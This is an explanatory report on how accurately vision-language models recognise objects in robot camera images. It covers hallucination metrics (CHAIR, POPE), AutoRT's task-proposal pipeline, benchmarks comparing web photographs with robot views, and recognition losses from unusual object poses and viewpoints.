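# How accurately vision-language models read images from robot cameras

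## How a robot gets its account of a scene, and how errors in it are counted

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Roboticists use VLMs to turn a robot's camera image into a scene reading, a description of the objects in view and their states. Some robots use this reading to choose their own practice tasks. The part of the system that suggests the tasks, called the proposer, may have no other information about the room, in which case an error in the reading leads it to suggest the wrong task.

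Developers train VLMs mostly on photographs that people took and posted online. A robot's pictures look different because its camera sits on its head or arm, points down at crowded surfaces, and often moves while recording. Researchers call this a distribution shift, meaning that the images a model receives in use differ from those it was trained or tested on. How much accuracy a VLM loses to the shift has to be measured, and the result depends partly on how errors are counted.

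### From image to text

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes how VLMs are usually built. A VLM has an image encoder, a language model, and a network that connects them. Developers first train the encoder on images and the language model on text. They then train the parts together on captioned images until the language model can produce a sensible caption. Finally, they tune the combined model on questions and instructions about particular images.

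One example is LLaVA-1.5, an open model that researchers often test. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) describes it as an image encoder, CLIP-ViT-L/14-336, joined to the language model Vicuna by a small two-layer network. The encoder takes an image of 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, the two sizes given in its name. This makes 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in total. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the patch contains and something of its surroundings. The two-layer network converts these vectors into the form in which the language model receives words. The language model processes them together with the question, computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, adds one to its answer, and repeats.

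Newer models accept larger images but still limit the number of image vectors. Ding and Zhang (2026) point out in *SpecLook* that a small object therefore gets only a few of them. In the 576-patch case, a mug one-twelfth as wide as the picture covers about two patches across and two down, so nearly all the language model's information about it comes from four vectors.

### AutoRT, from camera image to task list

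Google DeepMind ran its AutoRT system on a fleet of office robots to collect training data. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) prints the prompts for the system's language model in full, so readers can follow what information reaches each step from picture to task.

The robot first drives to a spot with something to handle, using a map of detected objects that a VLM helped to build. It takes a picture, and the VLM describes the scene and lists five objects in it. In the paper's example these are soap, napkin, snack, cloth and sponge.

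A separate language model then acts as the proposer. Its prompt opens with a role (a robot working in an office) and a list of rules that Ahn and colleagues call a robot constitution. The rules forbid tasks that involve people or animals, sharp objects or electrical equipment, and tasks that need two arms or a heavy lift. After the rules comes the VLM's text, pasted into slots for the scene and for the objects. What the prompt asks for depends on the controller that will run the arm in that episode:

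- For a human operator at a remote control, the prompt asks for ten tasks, and asks that they be dexterous ones rather than plain pick-and-place.
- For RT-2, a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, meaning a model that turns images and an instruction directly into robot movements, it asks for ten tasks in a fixed set of forms such as "pick x" or "move x near y".
- For a scripted picking routine it asks for three "pick" tasks, and here the proposer gets the object names alone, without the description.

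A second prompt to a language model filters the proposals. It repeats the rules, lists the controllers, and tells the model to assign each task to a controller or reject it with a reason. The prompt includes example answers: peeling a banana takes two arms, a door is too heavy, and "pick up a shadow" must be rejected because a shadow is not a real object. AutoRT picks one of the remaining tasks at random and the robot attempts it.

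Neither the proposer nor the filter receives the image, and the filter's prompt contains only the proposed tasks, not the list of objects. The filter can reject a task involving the shadow because of what the word means. But if the VLM lists a sponge that isn't on the table, "pick sponge" is still a sensible task, and nothing in the filter's input shows that the sponge is missing. A human operator who takes over the arm can look and refuse, but the scripted routine has no such check. Ahn and colleagues list hallucinated objects among the failures that can spread through the system.

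### The head camera and the wrist camera

AutoRT's robots each have a wheeled base, one arm with seven joints, and a camera on the head. A head camera captures most of a table in one image, from above and at some distance, so each object is small in the frame and the robot's own arm can block its view.

Many robots also have a wrist camera, fixed to the arm near the gripper. It gives a close view of the gripper's fingers and whatever lies just beyond them. Objects appear large, often too large to fit in the image, and the rest of the table is out of view. The camera moves with the gripper, so the image rotates when the gripper turns. Images from either camera are called egocentric, a term for images from any camera carried on the body of the person or robot that acts.

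### Three kinds of error

A scene reading can go wrong about objects in three ways, and each leads to a different wrong task.

A *miss* is a failure to name an object that is in the image. The robot loses practice with that object, because the proposer cannot generate tasks involving an object absent from its text. A miss can also make the robot less safe. AutoRT's rule against sharp objects is applied to the text, so a knife missing from the text cannot trigger it, and the robot may reach for a cloth lying next to the blade.

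A *misidentification* happens when the model detects an object but gives it the wrong name. The robot then treats the object as if it were something else. When AutoRT's operators asked for gardening tasks, one proposal was to water the plants from a bottle on the table, which works only if the bottle holds water. People make such errors too. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, rechecked the human labels of a set of web photographs and found a scooter labelled as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, and a kite over someone's shoulder as an umbrella.

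An *object hallucination* occurs when a model's description includes an object that is not in the image. The robot then has a task with nothing to act on. Its gripper may close on air, or its controller may pick up the nearest object instead. In the second case, the robot's records can pair an instruction about a sponge with video of a napkin.

A robot's account of a scene also includes the state of objects, such as whether a drawer is open or a cup is full, but the measures below leave that out. Li and colleagues consider only whether an object is present, not its number, attributes or position.

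### Precision, recall and the CHAIR rates

Precision is the share of named objects that are present in the scene. It equals TP / (TP + FP), where true positives (TP) are objects named and present, and false positives (FP) are objects named but absent. Recall is the share of objects in the scene that are named. It equals TP / (TP + FN), where false negatives (FN) are objects present but not named. *Beyond Logits* (2026) gives the same definitions for hallucination tests. Researchers often combine precision and recall into the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

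Suppose a table holds eight objects: a mug, a sponge, a banana, a soda can, a stapler, a notebook, a roll of tape and a phone charger. The model names five things: mug, sponge, banana, soda can and spoon. Four of the five names are right, so precision is 4/5, or 80%. Four of the eight objects were named correctly, so recall is 4/8, or 50%, and F1 is about 62%. The model may have invented the spoon or mistaken the stapler for one. The scores are the same in both cases, because the spoon counts as a false name and the stapler as a missed object, so an operator has to look at the image to tell which happened.

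The example also shows a limit in AutoRT's design. A model that may name only five objects can reach at most 5/8 (62.5%) recall on this table, even if it recognizes all eight, so some misses come from the request rather than from perception.

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), an older measure that covers only hallucination. Its object-level rate is the number of hallucinated objects divided by the number of objects mentioned. Its sentence-level rate is the share of captions that contain at least one hallucinated object. In the example table, the object-level rate is 1/5, or 20%, which equals one minus precision. The sentence-level rate is 100%, because the only description contains a hallucinated object. Over many descriptions, the sentence-level rate depends on how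 many objects each one names. If each of five named objects had an independent 20% chance of being false, about 67% of the descriptions would contain a false one (1 − 0.8⁵).

To decide which objects in a caption were hallucinated, Rohrbach and colleagues used MSCOCO, a large set of photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. Their program splits a caption into words, reduces plurals to singulars, and maps synonyms onto the 80 names, so that "player" becomes "person" and a "hot dog" does not count as a dog. It then compares the result with both the object labels and the captions that people wrote for the picture. Using either record alone made CHAIR rates falsely high, because the labels include "dining table" but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and human captions skip many objects.

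CHAIR does not penalize a model for leaving objects out. Rohrbach and colleagues explain that a caption is a summary and need not list everything. That is fair for captions, but it makes CHAIR a poor measure to use alone for a robot. A model that named only the mug on the table of eight objects would get a perfect CHAIR score of 0%, with a recall of 12.5%.

The wording of the prompt also affects the rates. Li and colleagues asked LLaVA, an early VLM, for "a short caption" of each image and measured an object-level CHAIR rate of 10.5% and a sentence-level rate of 32.7%. When they asked for "a brief description", the average answer grew from 64 to 91 words, and the rates rose to 18.8% and 62.7%. Rewording a robot's request for a scene description may change the hallucination rate as much as switching models would.

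### POPE's yes/no questions

Partly because of that instability, Li and colleagues built a different test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation). POPE supplies the object names itself and asks, for each, whether there is one in the image. The answer is yes or no, so scoring needs no caption parsing. The standard version uses 500 MSCOCO images with six questions each. Three ask about objects that are there and three about objects that are not. The absent objects come from one of three procedures:

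- *Random*: any of the 80 kinds that the image lacks.
- *Popular*: the kinds most frequent in the whole image set that this image lacks.
- *Adversarial*: the kinds that most often appear together with the objects in the image, such as skis for a picture with a snowboard.

Each version has 3,000 questions, half with the answer yes. A model that always says yes gets 50% accuracy, 100% recall and an F1 score of 66.7%, so a model with an F1 in the high sixties is not telling the yes questions from the no questions. Several models from 2023 had this problem. MultiModal-GPT answered yes to every question in the popular and adversarial versions, and LLaVA answered yes to more than 95% of the questions in every version. LLaVA's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.78 points across four phrasings of the question, compared with 3.22 for its object-level CHAIR rate across four caption requests. Part of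 that consistency, though, must come from LLaVA's tendency to say yes whatever the phrasing.

Li and colleagues checked in two models whether yes/no answers about objects reflect what the model would write unprompted. InstructBLIP's captions mentioned none of the 1,303 objects it said were absent, and MiniGPT-4's mentioned five of the 1,445 that it said were absent.

Recent models do much better than those of 2023. Ding and Zhang measured Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model with about two billion parameters, at 92.1% accuracy on random questions, 89.1% on popular ones and 87.6% on adversarial ones. *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* (2026) reports 81% to 83% for the older but larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Neuhaus and Hein tested 17 open models in 2025, and Ovis2-8B was among the best. The table gives accuracy in percent on the original labels. All these models have open weights, and the comparisons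 do not include closed models from the large American laboratories.

| Model | Measured by | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (2023) | Li and colleagues | 54.4 | 52.4 | 50.8 |
| InstructBLIP (2023) | Li and colleagues | 88.7 | 81.4 | 74.4 |
| Ovis2-8B | Neuhaus and Hein | 92.3 | 90.5 | 88.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring* | 81.4 | 82.5 | 82.3 |
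| Qwen3-VL-2B | Ding and Zhang | 92.1 | 89.1 | 87.6 |

Differences of a few points in such a table mean little, partly because many of POPE's labels are wrong or ambiguous. Neuhaus and Hein had two people recheck all 500 images and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Of the "no" labels, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% were ambiguous. The wrong "no" labels mostly involved objects that are hard to see, such as people behind glass or chairs hidden behind a tennis player. After correction, the best average F1 rose from 90.1% to 94.2%, and the former leader, InternVL2.5-26B, fell to tenth. Neuhaus and Hein regard the benchmark as close to saturated.

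The other reason is the test software. Jayakumar and Thilak scored the same LLaVA-1.5 outputs in two ways. The adversarial F1 was 76.1% with a rule that compared the scores of two vocabulary entries the model never produced as answers, and 82.2% with a rule that covered the entries it did produce. They measured Qwen2-VL-7B at 84.6%. *ESC* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 3.4% for the same model on the same questions, so its setup must have recorded almost no correct "yes" answers.

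A single score also doesn't show whether a model tends to report absent objects or miss real ones, which matters to a robot's operator. On the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B found 99.0% of the objects present, at a precision of 84.8%. PaliGemma2-3B found 90.1%, at a precision of 96.0%. In a system like AutoRT, a describer with InternVL2.5-26B's error pattern would send the arm after more absent objects than one with PaliGemma2-3B's, but would leave fewer real ones untouched.

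POPE's precision figures also depend on half the questions being about objects that are present. A model that is right 90% of the time, whether the object is present or absent, has 90% precision on POPE. If the same model were asked about all 80 kinds of object at a table that holds eight of them, it would on average confirm 7.2 of the eight and 7.2 of the 72 absent ones, so half of its yes answers would be false. The real share would probably be lower, because most of the 72 would be easy to rule out, like giraffes and fire hydrants, but a POPE score does not carry over directly to a robot that asks about a long list of objects.

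According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, no single measure has become standard, and researchers usually report CHAIR and POPE together. Both usually use MSCOCO, a set of photographs collected from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so the scores in the table measure how well models read pictures that a person framed and thought worth keeping. MSCOCO also labels only 80 kinds of object, which include none of the five in AutoRT's example (soap, napkin, snack, cloth and sponge).

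## The drop in object recognition from web photographs to robot images

POPE and CHAIR use web photographs, so their scores don't show how many objects a VLM would miss or misname in a robot's pictures. Researchers who tested this got very different results. In 2017, the accuracy of image classifiers fell by more than 60 percentage points when the pictures came from a mobile robot. In 2026, the best VLMs named over 90% of the objects on a sparsely filled table. These figures come from very different tests as well as different models.

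### Matched and unmatched comparisons

To measure how much object recognition accuracy drops from web photographs to robot images, a researcher has to test one model on both, with the same kinds of object, the same list of possible names and the same scoring rule. A drop in accuracy then most likely comes from the difference in images.

Comparing scores from two different tests cannot show how much object recognition drops from web photographs to robot images. Ding and Zhang measured the small model Qwen3-VL-2B at 92.1% on POPE's random questions. Saccon, Faraci and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Can Describe, But Not Measure*, photographed objects on a table in front of a robot arm and found that Qwen3-VL-4B, a larger version, named 79.2% of them. The 13-point difference does not measure the effect of the robot's camera, because the tests also differ in format and objects. POPE asks yes/no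 questions, which a guess gets right half the time, while the tabletop test requires the right label from a list. The tables also held things like a wallet and ping-pong balls, which are not among POPE's 80 kinds of object. GPT 5.4 named 95.9% of the objects on those tables, so comparing its score with Qwen3-VL-2B's POPE score would suggest that robot images are easier to read than web photographs.

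Accuracy can also fall when a model trained on one set of web photographs is tested on another. In *Learning Deep Visual Object Models From Noisy Web Data*, Massouh, Babiloni and colleagues (2017) used fresh search-engine results to rebuild the 1,000 best-known categories of ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs sorted by object. They then trained AlexNet, an early neural network for naming objects, on each version. On a test with 200 categories, the AlexNet trained on ImageNet scored 58.5% on ImageNet pictures and 56.4% on the new ones. The AlexNet trained on the new pictures scored 59.2% on those and 37.9% on ImageNet. Changing collections therefore lowered accuracy by 2 to 21 points without a robot, so only a drop well beyond that range points to the robot's camera.

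Some papers explain the gap without measuring it. *Vlaser* (2025), which introduces a VLA model, describes the robot's viewpoint as the core difference between real robots and internet datasets. This may well be right, but the paper includes no real-robot experiments and addresses which training data help a robot policy, so it doesn't estimate how many more objects a model misses in robot images than in web photographs.

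### Mobile robots in 2017

For a matched comparison, Loghmani, Caputo and Vincze (2017), in *Recognizing Objects In-the-wild*, recorded images with a wheeled robot whose camera could turn and tilt. In each of ten sessions, they spread about 30 everyday objects around an indoor space. The robot drove between four fixed points for about an hour and scanned the scene at each, and they moved the objects at random between rounds. They ran the sessions at different times of day to vary the light. They then drew a box around every visible object in about 6,000 of the recorded frames, each 640 by 480 pixels, which gave more than 120,000 boxed views. The views showed 153 objects, three of each of 51 kinds, from fruit and packaged food to batteries and glue sticks.

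Loghmani and colleagues downloaded pictures of the same 51 kinds of object from Google, Yahoo, Bing and Flickr and removed the wrong results by hand, which left 50,547. They took five image classifiers, networks that give a picture one name from a fixed list, that had already been trained on ImageNet. They trained these further on three quarters of the web pictures, then tested them on the remaining quarter and on the robot's views. The robot's 40,000 samples far outnumber its frames, so they must be single objects cut out along the boxes, and the classifiers did not have to find the object first.

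They repeated the training with two other image sets, the robot's own views and an older laboratory collection that shows single objects on a turntable. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on | Mean of five classifiers | Best classifier (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web photographs | Web photographs | 93.8 | 95.6 |
| Web photographs | Robot views | 30.3 | 38.8 |
| Turntable pictures | Robot views | 28.1 | 33.7 |
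| Robot views | Robot views | 47.6 | 54.0 |

The classifiers trained on web photographs lost an average of 63.5 points of accuracy when tested on the robot's views. CaffeNet, a near copy of AlexNet, lost 65.6 points, about three times the largest loss in the web-to-web test by Massouh and colleagues.

Only part of this loss comes from a mismatch between training and test pictures. On robot images, classifiers trained on the robot's own views scored 17 points higher than those trained on web photographs, but this was still 46 points below the score of classifiers both trained and tested on web photographs. Part of that remaining gap must come from pictures that are hard for any classifier because the object is tiny or half hidden, and part must come from limited training data. Loghmani and colleagues trained on only two of the three objects of each kind and tested on the third. Variety in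 the training data also seems to matter a good deal, since classifiers trained on web photographs did slightly better on the robot's images than those trained on turntable pictures, even though turntable pictures look more like a robot's.

ResNet-50 scored 23.0% on the half of the robot's views with the smallest cut-outs and 27.3% on a set of partly hidden objects, but 55.8% on a set of objects with close neighbours. Loghmani and colleagues then rescaled the web training pictures and covered parts of them with random rectangles to imitate distance and occlusion. This raised ResNet-50's score on all the robot's views from 38.8% to 44.1%, but barely helped with the small cut-outs. The team could not separate the effects of lighting, background and viewpoint because these varied together in the robot's recordings.

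*Bridging between Computer and Robot Vision through Data Augmentation* (D'Innocente, Carlucci and colleagues, 2017) describes another attempt to make web photographs look more like a robot's. The researchers observed that web photographs usually show an object whole and centred, while a robot's software often crops it off-centre, too close or incomplete. They cropped ImageNet pictures to the object plus a 20% margin and, during training, zoomed in on random parts by up to a factor of two. They then used the trained networks to turn robot images into lists of numbers and fitted a simple classifier to those lists.

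The largest gain was about 7 points, from 90.7% to 97.9%, for AlexNet on pictures of objects in the hand of the humanoid robot iCub. That gain was measured at the network's last layer, where the ordinary version did worst. The gain between the two versions' best layers was 3.8 points. With the newer network Inception-v3, accuracy rose by about 4.5 points on a set of hand tools and 3 points on the turntable pictures, but on the iCub pictures it stayed level or fell by less than a point. All these scores are far above the 30% in the table, mainly because the final classifier was trained on pictures from the same robot dataset and each object appeared alone. Framing therefore explains a few points of the drop under easy conditions, but the study does not show how much it explains in a cluttered room.

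Massouh and colleagues also tested their networks on images from a service robot that recorded shelves, desks and counters over a long period. They describe the object images cut from these recordings as smaller, less sharp and taken from worse angles than web photographs. Because a network's vocabulary sometimes lacked the right name, they scored how close in meaning the chosen word was to the right one, from 0 to 1. Average scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.64, and for both networks the version trained on the newer web pictures did better. They did not score web photographs in the same way, so these averages cannot be used to measure a drop from web photographs to robot images.

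### ObjectNet

For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) had people take the photographs instead of a robot, and controlled how they took them. They paid 5,982 online workers to photograph objects in their own homes with their phones. An app described an object in a few words, usually without a picture, and assigned a room, one of three viewpoints (top, side or 45 degrees) and one of 50 rotations. The worker lined the object up with an animated box on the screen that showed the pose. The researchers kept 50,000 of the 95,824 pictures. These cover 313 kinds of household object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet.

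The ObjectNet paper tested six classifiers from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, on the 113 kinds of object that appear in both datasets. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet's pictures than on ImageNet's. The newer classifiers did better on both sets, but the gap stayed about the same. ResNet-152 named 29% of the ObjectNet pictures correctly. In a preliminary check with seven people, human accuracy was around 95%, so most of the pictures contain enough information to name the object.

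Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy on ObjectNet to its controls for background, rotation and viewpoint. ResNet-152's accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by about 15 percentage points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. But they ranked the settings separately for each kind of object before averaging, and with only a few pictures per rotation, such a ranking produces a gap by chance alone. Retraining the last layer of ResNet-152 on ObjectNet pictures helped less than it usually does on a new dataset. Training on eight pictures of each kind of object raised accuracy from 29% to 39%, and training on 64 raised it to 50%.

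Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, objected that the comparison between ImageNet and ObjectNet was not properly matched. Most ImageNet pictures show one object, whereas ObjectNet pictures often show several, only one of which counts as the right answer. A classifier that correctly names the bowl next to a labelled banana gets no credit. Borji drew boxes around the labelled objects in all 18,574 ObjectNet pictures of the kinds of object found in both datasets, and ran six classifiers on the boxed areas. Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than he measured on whole pictures, and 10 to 15 points higher than the scores that Barbu and colleagues had published, which were better than his own for whole pictures. For bananas, accuracy rose from 27% to 70%.

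Much of the original drop therefore came from the scoring rule or the object's surroundings, but a large gap remained. Borji calculated that even adding 25 points to the best published result would not close it. He also found many ObjectNet pictures that people struggle to recognize, which fits poorly with the 95% from the preliminary check. The scoring problem matters less for a robot than the remaining gap, because a VLM that lists everything in view can name both the bowl and the banana.

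### Later models on ObjectNet

Developers train the image encoders in today's VLMs to match billions of web pictures with their accompanying text, a different method from the one used for the classifiers of 2019. To name an object, the encoder compares the picture with each name on a list and picks the closest match. CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA-1.5, works this way. *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduces a newer encoder family called PE, reports scores for many such models. The table shows some of these scores, in percent.

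| Encoder | Parameters (billions) | ImageNet | ObjectNet, kinds shared with ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP-B | 0.1 | 76.2 | 70.7 |
| PE, small | 0.1 | 78.4 | 71.9 |
| PE, medium | 0.3 | 83.5 | 84.7 |
| CoCa | 1.0 | 86.3 | 82.7 |
| SigLIP2-g | 1.1 | 85.0 | 88.0 |
| PE, large | 1.9 | 85.4 | 88.2 |
| LiT-22B | 21.7 | 85.9 | 87.6 |

Some of the large encoders score higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, but the two scores cover different categories. The ImageNet score covers all 1,000 categories, including, as Borji points out, five types of turtle that are hard to tell apart. The ObjectNet score covers only household objects. The difference between the scores is therefore weak evidence that objects are easier to recognize from odd viewpoints than from ordinary ones.

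Comparing how much each column rises from one model to the next avoids most of this problem. From the smallest PE encoder to the largest, accuracy rose by 7.0 points on ImageNet and by 16.3 points on ObjectNet's more unusual pictures, so the gap, which Barbu and colleagues described as not shrinking, has narrowed a great deal. Some of the gain could come from training data that contains ObjectNet, because the pictures have been online since 2019. Barbu and colleagues put a one-pixel red border around each picture so that developers could search their training data for copies.

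ObjectNet's images are also easier to recognise than those from a robot's camera. Workers checked their photographs for blur, and most objects sit near the centre with little in front of them. ObjectNet has few of the small or half-hidden objects on which ResNet-50 did worst in 2017. An encoder that scores 88% on ObjectNet handles strange poses and backgrounds well, but may still fail to recognise a battery at the far end of a shelf.

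### VLMs on tabletop images

Two recent studies tested complete VLMs on pictures of tabletops. In the first, *Fake or Real, Can Robots Tell?*, Tavella, Drinkwater and Cangelosi (2025) placed ten real tools and ten 3D-printed plastic objects under a robot arm. A camera on the gripper photographed each object once from directly overhead, and a segmentation program cut it out of the picture. Eight open VLMs then described each cut-out in a few words.

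The authors scored the descriptions with several measures, including CIDEr (Consensus-based Image Description Evaluation), which compares a caption with one written by a person. For runs of n words, with n from one to four, it computes a similarity sₙ between 0 and 1, giving more weight to runs that are rare across the human captions. The score is 10 × (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄) / 4. Qwen 2.5 VL described one object as "metal tweezers", exactly as the human caption did, and scored 5.00, the maximum for a two-word caption because it contains no runs of three or four words. CIDEr measures agreement in wording, so a correct description in different words can get a low score.

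Qwen 2.5 VL had the highest average score on the real tools, 1.43, but its average fell to 0.60 on the printed objects. The averages of the other seven models also fell, including BLIP-2's from 0.94 to 0.13 and Gemma 3's from 1.26 to 0.80. Serious misidentifications included Mistral 3.1 describing a black wing nut as a filled chocolate and LLaVA 1.6 describing a black bolt as a firearm.

The evidence for a general drop is weaker than these averages suggest. Qwen 2.5 VL's scores on the real tools had a standard deviation of 1.83, larger than their mean. With ten objects in each set, the difference of 0.83 has a standard error of about 0.6, so a different twenty objects could have given a much smaller drop. All eight models' scores dropped, but this is weaker evidence than eight independent results would be, because the models all described the same twenty objects. On ROUGE, which measures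 how much of the human wording a caption contains, four of the eight models scored higher on the printed objects.

The two sets also contain different objects, with only the adjustable wrench, hammer and screwdriver appearing in both. Six of the ten printed objects are nuts and bolts, which the set of real tools lacks. Tavella and colleagues conclude that VLMs depend on familiar textures and materials. This is plausible, but the plain shape of a nut seen from above could explain part of the result. The study used the same camera for both sets, so it does not measure how a robot's camera affects recognition. It still shows that a VLM may misname plain plastic parts even with an unobstructed view from directly above.

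A second study, by Saccon and colleagues, appeared in September 2026 and tested newer models. They arranged 26 objects, including coloured blocks, bottles, boxes, tools and a cup, into 151 scenes on a robot's worktable, with one to five objects in each. They photographed every scene twice, once without markers and once with printed markers that identified the objects for the answer key. The models received the unmarked photograph and a list of permitted labels, and had to return each object's label, its position in the picture and its distance from the camera.

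Saccon and colleagues mainly measured recall, averaged over the scenes. They tried a second method in which the VLM first listed what it saw. A segmentation program called SAM3 then outlined each item, and the VLM labelled the items one at a time with the whole picture still in view.

| Model | Recall from the whole picture (%) | Recall with SAM3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 95.9 | 94.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.8 | 90.3 |
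| Qwen3.6-35B | 92.4 | 91.7 |
| GPT 5.4-Mini | 90.0 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 79.2 | 76.2 |
| GPT 5.4-Nano | 60.3 | 61.3 |

Isolating the object had added 20 to 30 points for the classifiers that Borji tested. Here it made almost no difference, and five of the six models did slightly worse. A VLM can evidently pick a few objects out of a whole picture without help. But the median error in the models' distance estimates ranged from 97 millimetres for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 414 for Qwen3-VL-4B, so a robot relying on these estimates would often reach to the wrong place.

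The test included no web photographs of its 26 objects, so these figures do not measure a drop, but they do limit how large it could be. Recall on web photographs with the same list could not exceed 100%, so GPT 5.4 could have lost at most 4.1 points in the change to these pictures, while GPT 5.4-Nano could have lost almost 40. The choice of model therefore matters a great deal even on an easy table. If misses were independent, GPT 5.4 would name all five objects in about 81% of five-object scenes, and GPT 5.4-Nano in about 8%.

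The test conditions were better than a robot choosing its own tasks would usually have. The pictures measured 1920 by 1080 pixels, almost seven times as many pixels as the 2017 robot recorded, and the tables held few objects. The answer key included the robot's own base and gripper wherever they were visible, which suggests that the camera was not mounted on the arm. The list of labels probably helped most, because the models did not have to come up with names and could rule out any that were not in the test. AutoRT's describer has no such list and has to name the objects itself.

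The recall figure also does not account for hallucinated objects. A model that listed all 26 object labels for every scene would reach 100% recall, but its precision would be at most 19%, since no scene held more than five objects. Nothing suggests that GPT 5.4 did this, but Saccon and colleagues did not publish a count of false names. Without that count, readers cannot tell how many of a proposer's tasks involve objects that are not on the table.

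## Unusual angles, camera heights and lenses

People usually photograph objects upright and from the front, with the camera level at about eye height and the object near the middle of the frame. Hardly anyone photographs the underside of a toaster. A robot takes pictures from wherever its camera is, and some of the objects around it have tipped over or face away from it.

This habit affects what an image encoder learns. CLIP measures how well a picture matches a name by the cosine similarity of their vectors. When the training pictures include few examples of an object from some angle, the vector for that view can end up closer to the name of another object with a similar outline. In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) gave LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP as its encoder, a picture of a mattress from such an angle, and the model described a computer. They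 attribute the error to web pictures containing many more closed laptops than mattresses seen from that side.

An unusual view can come from three changes, which may occur together:

- *The object turns.* A mug on its side appears at a new angle while the table behind it stays level.
- *The camera moves.* From above, an upright mug shows its rim and its inside, and the table looks different too. If the camera tilts sideways, the whole picture rotates.
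- *The lens differs.* A wide-angle lens fits more of the room into the picture, so an object near the centre covers fewer pixels. A fisheye lens also bends straight lines.

### Turned objects

*Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) measures how turning an object affects recognition. It uses 3D computer models of 17 objects, such as a jeep, a park bench and a folding chair. Abbas and Deny placed each one in front of three backgrounds and turned it through full circles in two-degree steps, producing 27,540 pictures. They chose objects that ResNet-50, an ordinary classifier, named correctly more than 90% of the time when upright, so most errors on the other pictures come from the turn.

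Abbas and Deny tested 38 image classifiers. On average, accuracy was 29.5 percentage points lower when the object was more than 10 degrees from upright. The loss ranged from 14.5 points, for a large network trained on 300 million images, to 45.5 points. Accuracy was lowest when the object was turned 90 degrees. Even the best network labelled a tank as a shield and a cannon as a harp. Some errors are unavoidable because the angle hides a key feature, for example the head of a hammerhead shark.

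Most of the loss does not come from hidden parts, though. Rotating an object clockwise within the picture hides none of it, yet most classifiers did only slightly better on these pictures than on ones where the rotation showed a different side. Abbas and Deny also rotated the background along with the object, as happens when a robot's camera tilts sideways. The best classifiers did better on these pictures than on those with a rotated object against a level background, but most of the weaker ones did worse.

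*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) evaluated people and five image classifiers that had done well in similar earlier tests. With unlimited viewing time, people clearly outperformed the classifiers on unusual poses, so the pictures contained information that the classifiers did not use.

A turned object in a robot's picture is often small as well. Abbas and Deny found that a classifier's accuracy on objects both turned and shrunk was close to its accuracy on turned objects multiplied by its accuracy on shrunken ones. For example, a classifier that correctly names 80% of turned objects and 80% of small ones would name about 64% of those that are both. Across the 38 classifiers, turning and shrinking objects together lowered accuracy by 24.5 to 78.2 points.

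The losses were much smaller on images of real objects. Abbas and Deny took about 10,000 images from CO3D, a collection made by paid workers who filmed everyday objects while walking around them. On ten kinds of object, the classifiers scored an average of 5.2 points lower on these images than on ImageNetV2, a newer set of web photographs. Two CLIP models and two other networks with very large training sets did almost equally well on both. The workers probably never filmed many of the stranger angles, because the objects they walked around were mostly upright. A robot driving around an upright chair would see similar views, but one sorting a bin of tipped-over bottles would see views closer to those in the rendered pictures.

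*RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tests whether VLMs can judge a picture's orientation, which is a different skill from naming what it shows. The benchmark rotates pictures by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and asks models to identify the rotation. Most models reliably recognized upright pictures and some recognized upside-down ones, but none could reliably tell 90 degrees from 270, even after further training on the task. A robot therefore shouldn't rely on a VLM to work out which way up a tilted picture goes. It usually doesn't need to, because its joint sensors record the camera's tilt and ordinary software can turn the picture upright before the VLM sees it.

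*Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested twelve VLMs on two views of the same object. They could tell whether the object had rotated with an average accuracy of 87.8%, but they could not tell how far. This limits what a robot can learn from a VLM about an object's state, such as how far someone has turned a tap or dial.

### Views from around the object

In *Active Open-Vocabulary Recognition*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2023) kept the object still and moved the camera. They rendered 3D models of 55 kinds of object from 144 directions, 30 degrees apart, and had an early version of CLIP choose among the 55 names. Accuracy averaged 23.8% over all directions and was 40.1 points higher when they counted only the best direction for each kind of object. The average understates what a robot could expect, because the directions cover the whole sphere, including views from underneath that a robot's head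 camera would rarely get.

A repeat of the test used Habitat, a simulator with scanned indoor scenes. The simulated camera faced each of 4,659 household objects from at most three metres away, then circled it in 30-degree steps, staying level. CLIP named 26.8% of the objects correctly from a random view and about 67% from the best view of each object, a difference of 40.2 percentage points.

A robot would find it hard to reach that best-view figure, because Fan and colleagues chose the view after checking the answers. An object counts as recognized if any one of up to 12 attempts succeeds, and some attempts succeed by luck. The figure is still useful as an upper limit. If 12 attempts succeeded independently at 26.8% each, CLIP would name about 98% of the objects correctly at least once. It reached only 67%, so it failed on about a third of the objects from every angle tried, and a better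 camera position on the same circle would not have helped with those.

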